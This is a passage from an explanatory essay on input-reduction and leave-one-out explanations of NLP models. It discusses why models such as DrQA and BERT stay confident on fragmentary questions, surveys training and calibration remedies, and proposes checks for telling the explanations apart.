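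Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete inputs as well as complete ones. In their method, Counterfactual Training, each example appears twice in a batch, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Both copies have the same correct label. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more robust on incomplete inputs.

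Counterfactual Training also made it harder for a search to find a subset of words that preserved a prediction. The search kept between 5% and 50% of the words. On SNLI, the best selections made ordinary BERT models 1.65 points *more* confident on average than the full text did, but they lowered the confidence of models with Counterfactual Training by 14.16 points. Ordinary models are therefore confident on fragments partly because they have never trained on any.

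The other four datasets in the comparison showed no large change of this kind. They are less relevant to a case like "Broncos", though, because Hase and colleagues removed words only from the document in those datasets, not from the question.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method with the language model RoBERTa. They leave half of each training batch complete and mask a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all. On 16 datasets, this didn't reduce accuracy on complete inputs. When they masked every word, models trained with masking were about as accurate as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary models were less accurate than that, a clear sign that masked text disrupted their predictions.

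With these models, leave-one-out was among the most faithful methods compared. The test masked the highest-scoring words first, recalculated the scores after each round, and measured how much further performance fell than with random masking. On film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8. On a question-answering task they were level, at 40.2 and 40.3. Such a test may favour a method that also masks words, as Pham and colleagues found with BERT's fill-ins. Still, the result shows that masking one word at a time can work well once the model has been trained on text with gaps.

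A model can also train this way from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to restore masked tokens. It therefore has a learned representation of a position that contains no information, which an analyst can use in place of a deleted word. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap also reflects other features meant to make the model easier to interpret.

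Someone who can only query a finished model can't retrain it, so Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct its outputs. In one of their examples, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a model's diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They learn a simple adjustment, *Wz* + *b*, to the model's raw scores *z*, so that its prediction for an incomplete input matches its prediction for the complete one as often as possible. They tested this on medical images, tables and, using Llama-3.1-8B, medical exam questions.

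The method needs a fixed set of classes, so it would not work directly on DrQA, whose possible answers differ for every passage. It also addresses the opposite problem, in which a gap changes an answer that should have stayed the same, as happened with the brain scan. In the Broncos question, the model's confidence should have fallen, but the gap left it unchanged.

Another proposal, for current language models, is to remove words gradually. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build on a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. They adjust the scores so that every attribution method keeps the same share of the text on average, which makes the comparison fairer. But each run still replaces whole word vectors with zeros, which isn't clearly more natural than deletion.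 In Hase and colleagues' experiments with BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than a mask token did.

The objection that the inputs are unnatural is strongest for inputs cut down to one or two words and weaker for leave-one-out, which removes a single word. Deleting one token reduced the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifiers only slightly. DrQA's responses also don't look arbitrary, since it gave the same answer, with probabilities close to 0.9, to five successive versions of the incomplete question.

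*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* found that incomplete questions are not unusual in a system that the public uses. Most of them are presumably grammatical, but a developer still can't dismiss a confident answer to an incomplete question as something that happens only in a laboratory.

### A usable signal

Longpre and colleagues question whether the remnants are as meaningless as they look. They repeated input reduction on six question-answering datasets with BERT and XLNet, two models pretrained on large amounts of general text. Earlier studies had found the confidence of pretrained models more reliable than that of older networks, so if unreliable confidence caused the short remnants, their remnants should have been longer. But questions that averaged between 8 and 19 tokens still shrank to between 1.05 and 2.65.

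BERT was also more confident on the remnant than on the full SQuAD question in 85% of cases. This is partly a result of the procedure, which at each step deletes the word whose absence leaves confidence highest. But it shows that a model with generally better-calibrated confidence can still have very high confidence on a fragment.

The remnants also overlapped more than chance would predict. When Longpre and colleagues trained BERT twice with different random seeds, the remnants for the same question overlapped by 57.1% on average (tokens shared by the two remnants, divided by the number in both combined), compared with 13.8% for random cuts of the same length. The random starting values that worried Hase and colleagues therefore explain only part of what happens. BERT's remnants also overlapped with DrQA's by 32.1%.

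Longpre and colleagues tested whether remnants produced by a model trained on one dataset were useful to a model trained on another. On average, the second model's score on the remnants was 46.6% of the way from its score on random cuts to its score on full questions. For example, if it scored 20 on random cuts and 60 on full questions, it would score about 39 on the remnants.

They take this as a sign that the remnants contain real information about the answer and don't just match the quirks of one dataset. But they chose each remnant because one model kept its answer, and a similar model may keep it for the same bad reason. The datasets had also been converted to the same format, in which every question has an answer in its passage. Models trained on any of them could learn to pick a likely-looking span and make little use of the question.

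The SQuAD results support this suspicion. The most common remnant, at 40%, was an empty question, so whatever led the model to its answer in those cases was in the passage. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions may have favoured certain kinds of fact, and a model can learn which ones.

People did get some information from the remnants. In a test with 100 SQuAD examples, they scored 41.6 with BERT's remnants, 26.5 with random cuts and 91.2 with full questions. The 15-point advantage over random cuts is substantial, though Longpre and colleagues call it slight, and the small sample makes it imprecise.

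Their most practical finding comes from testing the entropy training that Feng and colleagues had recommended. They trained BERT with a similar penalty and tested it on the dataset it was trained on, on other datasets, and on SQuAD passages with misleading sentences added. The table shows the change in F1.

| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
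| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

The penalty made the remnants longer and easier for people to use, raising their score from 41.6 to 60.7. But the models lost an average of 2.7 points on other datasets, which suggests that some of what the penalty suppressed was useful. Most of the loss comes from TriviaQA and SearchQA. For models trained on SQuAD, the margin of error for the loss includes zero.

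SQuAD models also became 3.1 points better at resisting misleading sentences. Many of those sentences work by changing a name, as with Kenya and Tanzania, so the penalty may have helped with the kind of neglect in the Broncos question. Longpre and colleagues also used a larger weight than Feng and colleagues (0.1 instead of 0.001) and applied it throughout fine-tuning, so a milder penalty might do less harm.

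More recent work confirms that language models can extract information from text that people find unreadable. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings that two small models could translate back into a given sentence. They then asked five other models questions about invented facts written as such strings. The models averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 98% for normal text and 54% for shuffled words with extra symbols.

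This shows that a text can look like nonsense and still be informative. But Duan and colleagues searched for strings that preserved the meaning, and their garbled sentence about the company GoldMine still contained the pieces of its name. Input reduction removes words without checking what they meant, and the words left in the question don't identify the team it was about, whatever their order.

A model may still be able to infer what is missing. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tests whether language models do this when they see only the answer options of a multiple-choice question. The model first infers a question from the options and writes it down, then answers it. For comparison, it also answers an unrelated question with the same options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines models that reason in writing before they answer, and finds that without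 the question they often use more sophisticated strategies than picking up simple cues.

Better inference might also explain why some large models can lose more of a prompt without changing their output. In Alfageeh and colleagues' experiments with a worked example, the two models with about 70 billion parameters could lose 79% and 86% of the text, while an 8-billion-parameter model could lose only 52%. But size isn't the only factor, since a 24-billion-parameter model could lose the least, at 44%.

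### What counts as using a word

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a word. Under leave-one-out, a model uses "Broncos" if removing the name changes its confidence. For De Cao and colleagues, it uses the name if its internal state doesn't yet show that the name can be dropped. A model could process the name through most of its layers and still be just as confident in its answer without it. It would then use the name by the second definition but not by the first.

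Removing words can also change how a model reaches its answer without changing the answer. When Adeyemi and colleagues removed articles, prepositions and similar words from prompts, GPT-5.4 received 15.3 fewer tokens on average but produced 18.0 more, mostly hidden reasoning. GPT-4o's output hardly changed in length. Comparing answers would miss the extra reasoning on a question that GPT-5.4 still answered correctly.

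The appropriate definition depends on the analyst's purpose. Analysts who want to understand how a network reaches its answers need to look inside it, but a substitution test can show whether it would give the wrong answer about the Panthers, whichever definition they prefer.

### What a model should do with a fragment

The training methods above also differ in what they treat as the right response to an incomplete question. Feng and colleagues' entropy term rewards the model for giving every answer the same probability. The two sentences about the Broncos and Panthers contain 29 words, so if they were the whole passage, the model would be rewarded most for giving each word, including "the" and the names of the hotels, a probability of about 0.03 of starting the answer. A reader would be more certain, because "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" still leaves only two practice sites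 as possible answers.

Counterfactual Training rewards behaviour closer to a reader's. Because the fragment keeps its original label, the model minimises its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right. Suppose similar fragments refer to each of two teams half the time. A model that splits its probability evenly has an average loss (negative log-probability of the right answer) of 0.69, while one that gives 0.9 to one team averages 1.20. Training would therefore push the model towards an even split, but the model could still use any clue that predicts the answer. Longpre and colleagues' penalty discourages the use of such clues, which may be why it lowered scores on other datasets.

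In an exam, the best response is to pick the likelier option. A model can do that and still give a confidence of about 0.5. Without "Broncos", DrQA's confidence was 0.81 for the start and end of the answer combined. That is too high by any of these standards unless the remaining words make Stanford the right answer about four times out of five.

### Telling the explanations apart

An analyst can find out which explanation fits a particular model with a few more runs.

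| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Where did the team practice for the Super Bowl?" | Confidence falls to about 0.5 | The model's high confidence was a response to the unnatural gap |
| Reword the passage so that both teams "practiced at" a place | Confidence falls to about 0.5 | The model was relying on a clue in the wording |
| Delete the name from many such questions | Accuracy is far below confidence | The model is overconfident |
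| Change "Broncos" to "Panthers" | The answer changes to San Jose State | The model uses the name when it is there |

The question about "the team" is as uninformative as the one with the word deleted, but it is grammatical and a person might well ask it. If the model is still about 90% confident in its answer, ungrammatical input can't be the reason.

To run the check on many questions, the analyst should choose passages with at least two candidate answers and decide in advance which word to delete from each question. Remnants from input reduction are unsuitable because they always preserve the original answer, so even a badly overconfident model could look accurate. With a fair sample, a model with a confidence of 0.8 has found a usable signal if it is right 80% of the time, but not if it is right only half the time.

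The results can also support more than one explanation. A model might switch correctly to San Jose State when asked about the Panthers, yet remain 90% sure of Stanford when the question names no team. Such a model uses the team's name when the question includes it, but is overconfident when the name is missing. It would be safe to use with a form that requires a team's name, but not with a search box that accepts any text.
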